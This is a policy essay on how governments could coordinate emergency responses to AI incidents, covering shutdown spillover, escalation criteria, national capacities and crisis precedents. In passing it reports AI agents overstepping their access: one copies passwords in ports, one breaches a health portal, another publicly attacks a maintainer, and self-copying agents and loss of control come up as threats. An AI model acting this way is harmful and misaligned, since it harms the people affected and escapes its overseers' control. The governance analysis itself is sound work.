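His June proposal came closer to an emergency power. It would have let the government block the deployment of a model that failed its tests, or reverse it afterward, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a plan in which the evaluator could not block a deployment.

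The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits that no AI developer may cross, with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed it. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have announced no such agreement. Crossing a red line could trigger a shutdown protocol, but officials would still need to know whom to call and what to switch off.

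### Where the customers go

These proposals concentrate on the system that stops. Its customers still have work to do, and they will take it somewhere else.

Suppose three providers do all the AI work in a region of several countries. X carries 50 units of demand, Y carries 30 and Z carries 20. Y can carry at most 36 and Z at most 24, so together they can take on only 10 more units. Country A finds a dangerous fault in X's model and suspends it. All of X's data centres are in A, so the neighbouring countries lose the model too.

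X's customers turn to Y and Z, which now face 100 units of demand. If the two companies put their existing customers first, they can serve 10 of the 50 displaced units, and the other 40 go unserved. If they serve requests at random, each request has a 60 percent chance of being answered. A hospital in country B that has always used Y, and has never used the faulty model, then loses two in five of its requests. Software that gets no answer usually retries within seconds, which adds to the load.

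Officials in B see Y failing. If nobody has told them about the suspension in A, they may suspect that Y has the same fault and suspend it too. Z would then have room for 24 units and a demand of 100.

A phone call from A could prevent this second suspension, but neither the call nor a rule making every country suspend X at the same moment would add capacity. Stock exchanges face a similar choice between halting trading in one share and halting the whole market, and researchers disagree about which keeps markets calmer.

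A shared rule can settle in advance who goes without. If hospitals, utilities and emergency services need 15 of the 100 units, Y and Z can serve them in full and use their remaining 45 units of capacity to cover a little over half of everyone else's demand. A narrower stop would help more. For example, the fault might affect only agents that act on other companies' systems, which account for 20 of X's 50 units. If A suspends only those agents, 20 units of demand move to Y and Z, which have room for 10, so the shortfall is 10 units instead of 40.

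### False alarms

The more systems a trigger covers, the more false alarms it produces. If monitors check 50 models once a day and wrongly report an emergency once in a thousand checks, they produce about 18 false alarms a year. If there are also two real emergencies that year and the monitors catch both, only about one alarm in ten is real.

Whether one in ten is good enough depends on what the alarm sets off. A stop is worth ordering when

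p > C / H

where p is the chance that the emergency is real, C is the cost of the stop and H is the harm it would prevent if the emergency is real. Say H is $500 million. Cutting off a few agents for an hour might cost $20 million, so a 4 percent chance would justify it. Suspending the whole model might cost $200 million and require a 40 percent chance. An alarm that is right one time in ten is therefore a good reason to cut off the agents and a bad reason to suspend the model. This is the best reply to the worry about false alarms: let weak evidence trigger small stops that expire on their own after a few hours, and require a person to approve anything larger.

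Shared rules still leave the problem of defining what triggers them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) used ten incidents to test a set of criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Five qualified for full coordination, two qualified for an alert, and three met neither threshold. Under these criteria, help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer all count as urgent, even without confirmed harm.

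The paper's comparison of those criteria is useful for deciding how to write a trigger, although they are not meant for shutdowns. California's law sets one of its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This threshold is clear, but an incident can do a lot of damage before reaching it. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms use lower figures, such as 100,000 affected clients or two affected member states, which a duty officer could check while there was still time to act.

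### Hospitals and utilities

A shutdown can hurt people who have nothing to do with the incident. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 forced hospitals to postpone operations just by crashing computers. A hospital that uses an AI model to read scans or check prescriptions could face the same trouble if that model were suspended. Its backup may fail too if it runs on the same model.

Exempting hospitals and utilities from a shutdown works when the danger comes from somebody else's use of the model, as with the agent in the ports. It works badly when the model itself is giving wrong answers, because hospitals should be among the first to stop using it. Attackers would also try to steal exempt accounts.

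A better reply is to ensure that essential services can run without any one model for a day or two. They could keep an older version ready, reserve capacity on a rival's model, or have a manual procedure that staff have practised. This costs money, and governments would have to require it well before an incident. Until they do, suspending a widely used model will remain risky, though leaving it running during a serious incident may be riskier.

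### Advantage to whoever does not stop

The objection politicians raise most readily is that rivals will keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this idea to companies, each of which gains by continuing regardless of what the others do, though all may end up worse off. Amodei makes a related case for binding rules, arguing that one company's defection could put the public at risk even if all the others operated safely. Leicht thinks that halting AI progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder.

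Supporters of slower control have several answers. Amodei would regulate AI at home while tightly controlling chip exports to China, blocking Chinese access to data centres abroad, and better protecting model weights. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could learn from or steal would be less capable. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposes letting countries sell into global markets only if their own rules meet a shared standard and pass an international audit. That could hold back a company that wants foreign customers, but it would do little about a military programme.

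These arguments matter a great deal for a slowdown that lasts years but much less for an emergency stop. A two-day stop takes up about half a percent of a year. OpenAI accepted a two-week pause in some of its training, and Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, both without any promise from rivals to do the same. A company whose service was offline for two days might lose customers permanently, but a rule that applied to every provider with the same fault would reduce that risk.

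The objection applies again if a system needs the other side's consent to restart. If Beijing could veto the restart of an American model, or Washington that of a Chinese one, a two-day stop could last six months, and neither government would agree to that. A protocol that both could accept would probably let each restart the systems on its own territory once it had told the other what went wrong and what had changed. Some governments would restart too early, but the others could still block the system at their own borders, though imperfectly.

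## The case for a standing international response arrangement

A lot of work remains after the American company switches off the agent in the ports. The Chinese ports have damaged booking records, and their staff don't know which passwords the agent copied. A smaller country on the same shipping routes may have nobody who can read the logs. Several governments are about to brief the press, each with its own idea of what happened. If nobody has divided up this work in advance, officials will have to do so while the damage grows.

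Supporters of a standing response arrangement want to settle in advance what triggers it, how to rate an incident's severity, who coordinates, and which roles officials should practise. The op-ed *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* starts by defining an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and is too much for any one country to handle.

The definition also covers events in which officials only suspect that AI was involved, since proof may come too late or never. After a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although investigations were still under way (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If the same attackers planned to hit other countries' benefit systems next,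 a warning would be most useful before the investigators finished.

Suspicion is also a bad basis for public accusations. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that governments use an existing technical channel before publicly blaming anyone abroad. They could exchange limited evidence there and find out what the other side intended.

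The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which came out of a roundtable in Athens, concludes that incidents come to light too late and that the capacity to respond exists only on paper.

### When an incident needs other countries

A standing arrangement needs to activate early enough to help, but not so easily that it wears out its staff. The framework of Gomez and colleagues is a detailed attempt to set that threshold. An assessor takes each incident through eight criteria, or gates, in order. The assessor can escalate the incident, which mobilises other countries; issue an alert, which sends them information or offers support; or discard it, in which case there is no international response.

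1. Causation. The assessor records whether an AI system helped cause the incident, with high, medium or low confidence. A yes passes at any level of confidence, and a confident no ends the assessment. If the answer is no but confidence is low, the incident stays open while people look for more evidence.
2. Scope. Some laws leave out military or national security systems. The framework excludes nothing, so every incident that passes the first gate also passes this one.
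3. Immediate triggers. An incident escalates at once if it involves expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights of a dangerous model that nobody has confirmed as contained, or a developer that can't confirm it is able to correct its system or shut it down.
4. Clustering. The assessor looks for recent incidents with the same root cause and adds up their harm. The search goes back about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as one faulty model, and 60 days for a shared way of using AI, such as companion chatbots. It goes back 90 days when different companies' models show the same bad behaviour, because those reports take longer to accumulate.
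5. Severity. The harm must fall into one of ten categories, which include physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The assessor then rates it from Level 1 (negligible) through minor, substantial and severe to Level 5 (catastrophic). Level 4 or 5 in any one category means escalation.
6. Spread. Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation. If harm is still spreading across a border, the incident escalates when containing it requires action abroad or when the harm is permanent. Otherwise the result is an alert.
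7. Irreversibility. This gate is for incidents that have stopped spreading but have done permanent damage with consequences for other countries. They escalate too.
8. Near miss. If an averted incident would have reached Level 4 or 5, and the same fault could affect other developers or countries, the result is an alert. The assessor discards everything else.

The seventh gate is hard to apply on the first day. The assessor has to judge whether anyone can stop the harm, whether the operator can regain control, whether engineers can restore the system, and whether society can recover. The first answer may take hours and the last may take years. For each of these, the framework uses a number D, which runs from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully permanent. The total damage is then

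I = C × N × D + R

where C is the cost for each affected person or organisation, N is how many there are, and R is the cost of getting to a new normal. Suppose an incident affects 10,000 firms at $50,000 each, and the first reports fit any D between 0.1 and 0.6. Leaving R aside, the permanent damage is somewhere between $50 million and $300 million. Gomez and colleagues would have the assessor work with 0.6 until better evidence arrives.

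This caution comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping other options open has value when an action might do permanent damage and its consequences are uncertain. If officials first rate an AI incident too high, they can lower the rating later, but if they rate it too low, the chance to contain the damage may be gone by the time they correct it.

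### One incident, gate by gate

Researchers found email addresses and access tokens for AI agents' accounts in the Moltbook database exposed in January 2026. The incident is a good test of the case for a standing response arrangement because so little went wrong.

The incident passes the first gate because the accounts belonged to AI agents, though someone could object that an exposed database is an ordinary security failure. The second gate excludes nothing. None of the immediate triggers applies, because the researchers took no model weights and the case involved no weapons or loss of control. Suppose the assessor knows of no recent incident with the same cause and judges this one on its own.

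Gomez and colleagues put the actual harm at Level 2 to 3, because the researchers reported the problem and the exposure ended within hours. That is below the severity threshold, and nothing is spreading once the exposure has ended. Moltbook can cancel the tokens, so there is little permanent damage to consider at the seventh gate. But criminals with the same access could have caused Level 4 or 5 harm, and other agent platforms may have the same weakness, so the eighth gate produces an alert.

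If criminals had got there first and emptied accounts in two countries, the incident would have escalated at the sixth gate, even if the sums were modest.

A stricter assessor might escalate the real incident too, by counting the exposure of addresses as confirmed harm in every country where Moltbook had users. The sixth gate sets no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it would call for an international response to a chatbot's billing error that cost a few customers money in France and Belgium. That looks like a drafting mistake, and a working version would need to set a minimum.

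### Ten incidents, and harm nobody can confirm

In the ten-incident test by Gomez and colleagues, these five escalated:

- a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to speed up spying on infrastructure in several countries
- sexualised images that xAI's Grok made of real people without their consent
- signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking among roughly half a million ChatGPT users a week
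- an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence
- a related network of more than 280 websites that seeded the internet with propaganda for AI models to learn from

Moltbook received an alert, and so did an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. No single image would have counted as a severe international incident, and the harm crossed that threshold only when the assessors clustered the images and added it up.

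The three discarded cases are less reassuring. One was a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI had allegedly failed to tell the authorities about the attacker's violent chats beforehand. Discarding this case makes sense under the first gate because the AI system had not caused the attack. The second involved Israeli military targeting systems. The framework itself has no exclusions, but the test excluded military cases, which removed what would have been the most severe of the ten incidents. Governments would probably insist on such an exclusion. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a case like this could at least go to another body.

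The third was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody knew whether AI had helped, and the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. Under the written rule for low confidence, the case should have stayed open pending more evidence. An arrangement meant to cover suspected AI involvement needs to keep such cases open and set a date to review them.

The test shows that the gates can sort quite different incidents, but ten selected cases can't show how often the gates would raise false alarms. The researchers also rated the cases themselves, and they accept that other assessors might judge differently.

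Their criticism of laws that wait for confirmed harm is stronger because it doesn't depend on the ratings. Suppose thieves copy a model in March and attackers use it against a foreign water company in June. The developer never hears about the water company, and the water company doesn't know which model the attackers used, so neither can provide the proof California's SB 53 requires that the theft caused harm. If the theft alone were the trigger, the warning could go out in March.

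Early signs of an incident are visible almost entirely to developers, who have the least incentive to report them, a problem Gomez and colleagues call detection asymmetry. But requiring developers to report would not be enough. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that some influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence services and journalists found these campaigns, so a response arrangement would also need to take reports from both groups.

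### Arguments about the level

Governments can dispute whether an incident meets any given threshold. A country whose company is at fault has a reason to rate an incident Level 3 when its neighbours rate it Level 4. The scales also differ. The OECD's has three tiers, from incident to disaster. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events on two measures. The first combines how many people are affected and how badly, and the second is how hard the harm is to interrupt. On the second measure, a fairly mild incident that nobody can stop could deserve more attention than a worse one that is already over.

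Legal language makes the arguments harder to settle. Under the EU's AI Act, one kind of serious incident is an infringement of obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. A duty officer can't determine overnight whether such an infringement has occurred, though a court can after a year of submissions. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on measurable substitutes for such criteria, and practising on real incidents to find the definitions that don't work.

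They also leave out whether somebody caused the incident on purpose, a question on which governments would be sure to disagree. Investigators rarely know the answer at the start, and a hospital without working software needs the same help either way. Washington and Beijing could agree that an incident was at Level 4 while still disagreeing about who was to blame.

The simplest remedy for a disputed rating is to let any affected government activate the arrangement and debate the rating afterwards. Some false alarms would result, but they would do little harm as long as the rating only brought in experts and information. If it also triggered model shutdowns, the outcome of every dispute about severity would affect a company's revenue.

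### What a coordinator would do

A coordinator is useful after the first warning, which a group message can deliver just as quickly. When twenty governments call back minutes later with the same questions, the company's security team has to choose between answering them and fixing the problem. A coordinator can take the calls, keep one current account of what is known, and find an expert for a country that has none.

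A standing arrangement could also detect patterns that no single country can. Suppose one company's model gives wrong drug doses in Portugal, and models from two other companies make the same mistake in Chile and Kenya. Each health ministry sees a Level 3 problem and deals with it alone. According to Gomez and colleagues, only a central body with incident data from many companies could realistically find such a pattern. So their fourth gate doesn't fully work unless someone looks for these patterns across companies.

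Critics can reasonably object that a coordinator without powers is one more office to consult in an emergency. How much delay it adds depends on whether governments must communicate through it. Truby's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* calls for a UN-backed framework with a single authorised channel for communication and containment. That would prevent contradictory messages, but an overloaded office or a dispute among its members would delay the whole response. A safer design would let governments contact each other directly and copy in the coordinator.

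In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which locked users' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Chatham House, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but it could coordinate the response because people trusted its technical judgement.

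That is encouraging for a coordinator that can only advise, although a national government backed this one. The ransomware stopped spreading after an independent researcher registered a web domain, so a coordinator should also make it easy for such people to contact it.

### Who could take the job

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will create a strong one in normal times. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has little reason to accept treaty limits. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. Smaller powers worry about losing access to the technology, and most regulators depend on the companies for information.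 They therefore expect rapid progress only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging.

The paper does not present that prospect as desirable, and it describes its approach as second-best. A crisis also doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the paper's account, governments worked together in 2008 because banks were failing in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble spread, and institutions able to act already existed. COVID-19 was at least as urgent, but governments argued about where it came from and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate. Few lasting arrangements for cooperation came out of the pandemic.

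This comparison gives reason to doubt that an AI crisis would bring governments together. If an AI incident looked like an attack, governments would dispute its origin from the first hour, and if it hurt only one side, the other might see it as an advantage.

The paper proposes preparing as much as possible before a crisis. Diplomats would draft treaties now, fixing the scope and main duties and including optional parts that governments could add to suit the crisis. This worked for the amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbon gases, whose drafting the United States led years before countries were ready to agree on it in Kigali in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues also propose preparing red lines that activate agreed procedures, emergency powers with defined triggers, technical means of shutting models down, and joint investigations that could give governments a shared account of the cause. Officials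 would practise in simulated crises.

The best reply to the objection about mandates is that existing bodies could do some of this within their current mandates, without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The UN's technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents.

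Events since March suggest the paper was slightly too pessimistic about modest agreements. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up their alert channel without waiting for a catastrophe. But an alert channel is much weaker than the binding commitments the paper discusses.

Wilkinson and colleagues favour giving the practical work to the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes already run joint tests, and some have agreements with the leading companies. Under the proposal, they would have a formal role in emergencies and the money to perform it. The network would also host teams of experts who could work across borders, starting among countries that already share intelligence.

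The network could probably help a friendly country quickly, but China was not among its founding members in 2024, so the network is poorly placed to handle an incident between the two leading AI powers. Funding is also a problem, since Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which the paper says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access to its models may also hesitate to declare an emergency about one of those models.

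*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. An international coordinator seeking China's participation would therefore not need to persuade its government that AI emergencies are possible.

The G20, a group of major economies, includes the United States and China. Britain will chair it in 2027, and on 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would have four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay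 out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Prompt reports and experts on loan would be useful in a response arrangement. But the announcement doesn't specify a coordinator, a threshold for calling on other countries or who would have to help. At this stage the Compact is mainly a set of principles for preventing incidents.

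Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of the United States and China. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Reaching that agreement may take a long time, and a serious incident could reach Britain before it has either the agreement or the law. Even a good coordinator would then be of limited use, because the officials it advised might not have the power to act.

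## The case for acting nationally first

People who would act nationally first think governments should fix that problem before they build anything international. A coordinator can ask a company to switch off a model, but only a government can fine the company, get a court order or send police to the data centre. Even if a treaty covered the agent in the Chinese ports, an American official, acting under American law, would have to order it stopped. On this view, alert channels, shutdown protocols and coordinators all depend on national powers that many countries still lack.

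Shared rules may also bind only careful participants. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining what they would do if a model became too dangerous. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of them had not done so by December 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. Anthropic had published a framework, but in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that rivals might keep going. These were company promises with no penalty for breaking them, so they are weak evidence about how a treaty with inspectors would work.

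A hypothetical example shows why doubters prefer defence. Suppose a country faces 20 units of risk from ten foreign developers, with 1 unit from each of eight careful ones and 6 from each of two reckless ones. A treaty that halves the risk from the careful eight but doesn't affect the other two lowers the total to 16. Domestic defences that stop half of all incidents, whoever made the model, lower it to 10. If the other two posed only 1 unit of risk each but still ignored the treaty, the treaty would cut the total from 10 to 6, and the defences would cut it to 5. So the advantage of defences over a treaty depends heavily on how much of the risk comes from developers who would ignore the treaty.

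### What Trump and Bessent have said

On 19 November 2026, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) in Shenzhen, President Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, also use the word "globalist". But IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology, and that he said, "We won't allow that to happen, frankly."

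The discrepancy matters for the national-first case because a president who rejects globalist rules can still want strong American ones, but rejecting robust rules of any kind would leave American officials with few powers to use in an emergency. Acting nationally would then mean relying on the companies.

Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed very careful management. He also seems open to some arrangements with other countries. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry said he called for cooperation on "super intelligence" when he met Xi that day.

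Bessent's position is similar but more diplomatic. In his speech in New York on 10 November, he said that the United States and China should "harbor no illusions about the differences" between them and that their approaches would not always converge (Lawder and Freifeld, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also promoted the alert channel and said the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He evidently thinks a country can warn a rival while refusing to share rules with it.

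In May, Bessent said he wanted the United States to settle its own best practices and values for AI and "then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also doubted there would be talks with China if China were ahead. So for Bessent, national strength comes first because it gets the other side to negotiate. Chinese officials could reason the same way, and then each government would wait to talk until it was ahead.

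### Defences that work whoever made the model

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for defence on grounds unrelated to rivalry. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They want a broad portfolio of defences, in which alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is only one part and resilience, which they call the most neglected part, is central. Such a portfolio can include alert channels and shared rules, so their argument for preparing at home is compatible with coordination.

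Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet. The comparison to electricity is helpful here because a fuse protects a house even if no one knows which appliance is faulty or where it was made. Similarly, a port that can close its booking system to automated customers has some protection whether the trouble comes from American agents, Chinese models or mistakes.

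Bessent said in May that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they repaired security flaws as more capable models arrived. He said it would then turn to regional and community banks. This work needed no foreign government's agreement, and attackers in any country can no longer exploit a flaw once it is repaired.

But such work is slow. If organisations are holding back the benefits of AI, they will probably hold back the defences too. Eleven large banks can hire the people they need, but thousands of small banks, clinics and water companies will find it much harder. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that the use of AI in American critical infrastructure is already growing faster than the ability to protect it. Two governments could staff a phone line long before either had finished this work.

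### China's four phases

China has gone further than most countries in fitting AI into a national emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases. Authorities first try to prevent emergencies and get ready for them, then watch for signs of trouble and warn people, then deal with the emergency itself, and finally repair the damage. Officials have used these phases for natural disasters, major accidents and epidemics. Xi Jinping asked for early warning and emergency response for AI in April 2025, two months after AI security first appeared in the new national plan. That September, TC260, the committee that writes China's information-security standards, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

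Suppose criminals start using a Chinese chatbot to write malware. In the first phase, before the misuse, the provider registers the service, passes a security assessment and writes an emergency plan. In the second, automatic monitoring of requests and answers detects the misuse, and staff rate its severity. In the third, the provider closes the criminals' accounts, fixes the weakness or suspends the service. In the fourth, it works out what went wrong and changes its plan.

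How far this covers AI depends on the kind of emergency. Registration is compulsory for public services that could sway opinion, but the TC260 guidelines are not binding. A related national standard lists 31 risks to test for, in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. A draft from February 2024 had also mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks and plans for what a company does when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Even these requirements would mostly cover the first two phases. Rules written for service providers do little to constrain somebody running downloaded weights at home.

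China's response to OpenClaw is a better guide to what the state can do quickly. This open-source AI agent spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In March, the national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or vital production data. Regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. Because the restrictions applied to users, regulators didn't need the developer's help. But this was a precaution in offices the state controls. Stopping an agent that was already running uncontrolled in private companies' systems would have been much harder.

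### What the United States, Britain and the EU have

China's phases are also convenient for comparing the others. Much of what the table lists comes from laws that governments wrote without AI in mind.

| Phase | China | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Registration and security tests for many public services | State laws requiring published safety frameworks | Voluntary testing with the AI Security Institute | Legal duties to assess the most powerful models |
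| Warn | Monitoring by providers, under non-binding guidelines | Reports to California, and to New York from January 2027 | Reports under general cyber and data-protection law | Reports to regulators, with the shortest deadline at two days |
| Respond | Orders to suspend a service | Court orders and pressure on companies | General emergency powers | Requests to withdraw a model; national cyber-crisis plans |
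| Recover | Reviews by providers | General disaster and cyber recovery | General disaster and cyber recovery | The same, plus a reserve of private cyber experts |

The United States is weakest in the third row. The Future Society, which campaigns for emergency planning, objects that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers a system crossing a dangerous capability threshold. Under New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, state officials will learn of an incident but will then have to improvise a response. The White House, despite its dislike of regulation, calls for federal incident response frameworks in its AI Action Plan.

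Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious harm and existing law isn't enough. The power is broad enough that ministers could use it against an AI emergency nobody foresaw, but it would be of little use against a company with no staff or servers in Britain.

Each EU member state must have a plan for large cyber incidents. Such a plan should help if an AI agent breaks into a power company, but it may not apply if a model starts giving doctors the wrong drug doses, because nobody has attacked anything. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful models adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

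The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mostly by people at Chinese institutions, used public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks, but only around 40 percent had them for emergency response and recovery. So at least a quarter could notice an emergency but had no settled way to handle it. Only about a fifth had stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI.

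More than half of the countries assessed were well established in international bodies and standards work, so their diplomacy is more developed than their ability to respond. This is probably the best evidence for working on national capacity first. But fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for warning other countries and holding joint exercises, and the World Internet Conference wants governments to link their separate efforts. The assessment can't show whether the gap in national capacity or the gap in cross-border arrangements matters more. It also relies on what governments publish, so it may miss secret plans and count plans that exist only on paper.

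### If one shared rule is wrong

Another reason to be wary of shared rules is that they reduce diversity. If every country uses the same rule to stop AI systems, one mistake in the rule stops them everywhere.

Suppose a rumour spreads that a popular model is dangerous, and each of five countries has a 2 percent chance of wrongly suspending it. If they decide separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five suspend it is

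0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000000003

or about three in a billion. If all five follow one rule that has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance is 2 percent. Separate decisions don't reduce the average number of mistaken suspensions, which is 0.1 in both cases. They make it far less likely that the suspensions all happen at once, so a country that has cut itself off can still get help from a neighbour whose systems are running.

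Separate decisions look less attractive when the danger is real. Say each country has a 10 percent chance of missing it. Under one rule, there is a 10 percent chance that everybody misses it. With separate decisions somebody almost always notices, but the chance that at least one country leaves the model running is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A slow response in one country may be tolerable when a model gives bad medical advice, since most of the harm stays in that country. But if an agent copies itself from one computer to another, one slow country may be enough to keep the incident going. The country that notices first can help the others only if it tells them. The diversity argument therefore counts against a single automatic shutdown rule but strengthens the case for an alert channel.

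The calculation overstates the benefit of diversity, because regulators' real mistakes would be related. Regulators in all five countries would be reading the same news and waiting for the same company's statement. Different rules on when to stop also don't help much if everyone uses the same software. China largely escaped the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 because few Chinese organisations used the company's products, partly thanks to Beijing's long-running policy of replacing foreign IT systems with domestic ones.

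### Foreign companies in a national plan

National plans tend to assume that someone at the AI company will answer when the government calls. Only companies can carry out most of the response measures that Zhang and colleagues list. The developer repairs the model or restricts access to it, and the firm that owns the computers watches for an AI system copying itself and cuts off that system's hardware. These companies will often be domestic for the United States or China, but they are foreign for most other governments.

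Suppose hospitals in Portugal use an American model that runs in a data centre in Ireland, and it starts altering patient records. Portuguese officials can tell the hospitals to disconnect it and restore the records from backups. But they can't read the provider's logs to find out which records it changed, or check that the company has fixed the fault. If the backups are with the same cloud company, even restoring the records would require foreign engineers. Officials may not even know there is a problem. Australia's government didn't know for months that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal in June 2026.

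Building everything at home would remove this dependence, but few countries could afford it, and their hospitals might end up with worse models. Writing the cooperation into contracts would be cheaper. A health ministry could buy only from providers that agree to keep logs for it, name an engineer who is on call at night, and report faults within an hour. This is still national action and needs no treaty, but it works best for large buyers. The EU can probably get such terms from an American company, while a country of five million people may have to take the standard contract.

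## Did mismatched trading halts make market crashes worse? 1987, 2010 and 2015

Supporters of shared rules expect a faulty AI model to do more damage if every country acts under its own law, because the model will stop in some places and keep running in others. The crashes of October 1987, May 2010 and August 2015 offer a test of this, because American exchanges halted trading under different rules from one another.

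Share prices were falling for other reasons on all of these days, so the task is to estimate how much the mismatched halts added to the falls. A fall caused by missing buyers or a broken link between markets usually reverses within hours or days, while one caused by bad news tends to last. The part of each fall that reversed is therefore a rough upper limit on the mismatch's effect, and panic will account for some of that part too. All times below are New York time.

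### Monday, 19 October 1987

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) wrote the fullest official account of the 1987 crash, usually called the Brady report after the task force's chairman, Nicholas Brady.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell more than 10 percent in the three days to Friday, 16 October 1987. Much of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a fund limits its losses by selling according to a formula as the market falls, mostly through index futures. Under a typical formula, a fund would sell more than 20 percent of its shares after a 10 percent fall. Funds using such formulas held at least $60 billion in shares, so they should have sold at least $12 billion by the weekend. They had sold less than $4 billion, and other traders could work out that they still had the rest to sell.

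On Monday, S&P 500 futures opened on time in Chicago at 9:30. In New York, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that the specialists, the dealers responsible for orderly trading in each stock, could not open many of their stocks. The Brady report counts 187 stocks that opened late, about 8 percent of those on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Forty-one were still closed at 11:30.

The late openings left the published index out of date, which misled arbitrage traders and helped push prices down and then up again. The index used Friday's closing price for every share that had not yet opened, so it was too high. Compared with it, futures looked cheaper than ever. The traders sent in orders to sell shares, planning to buy futures at lower prices afterwards. But the shares opened far lower, roughly where futures already were, so the traders sold for less than they had expected. From about 10:50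 they rushed to close their positions by buying futures. Futures jumped, and shares rallied for an hour.

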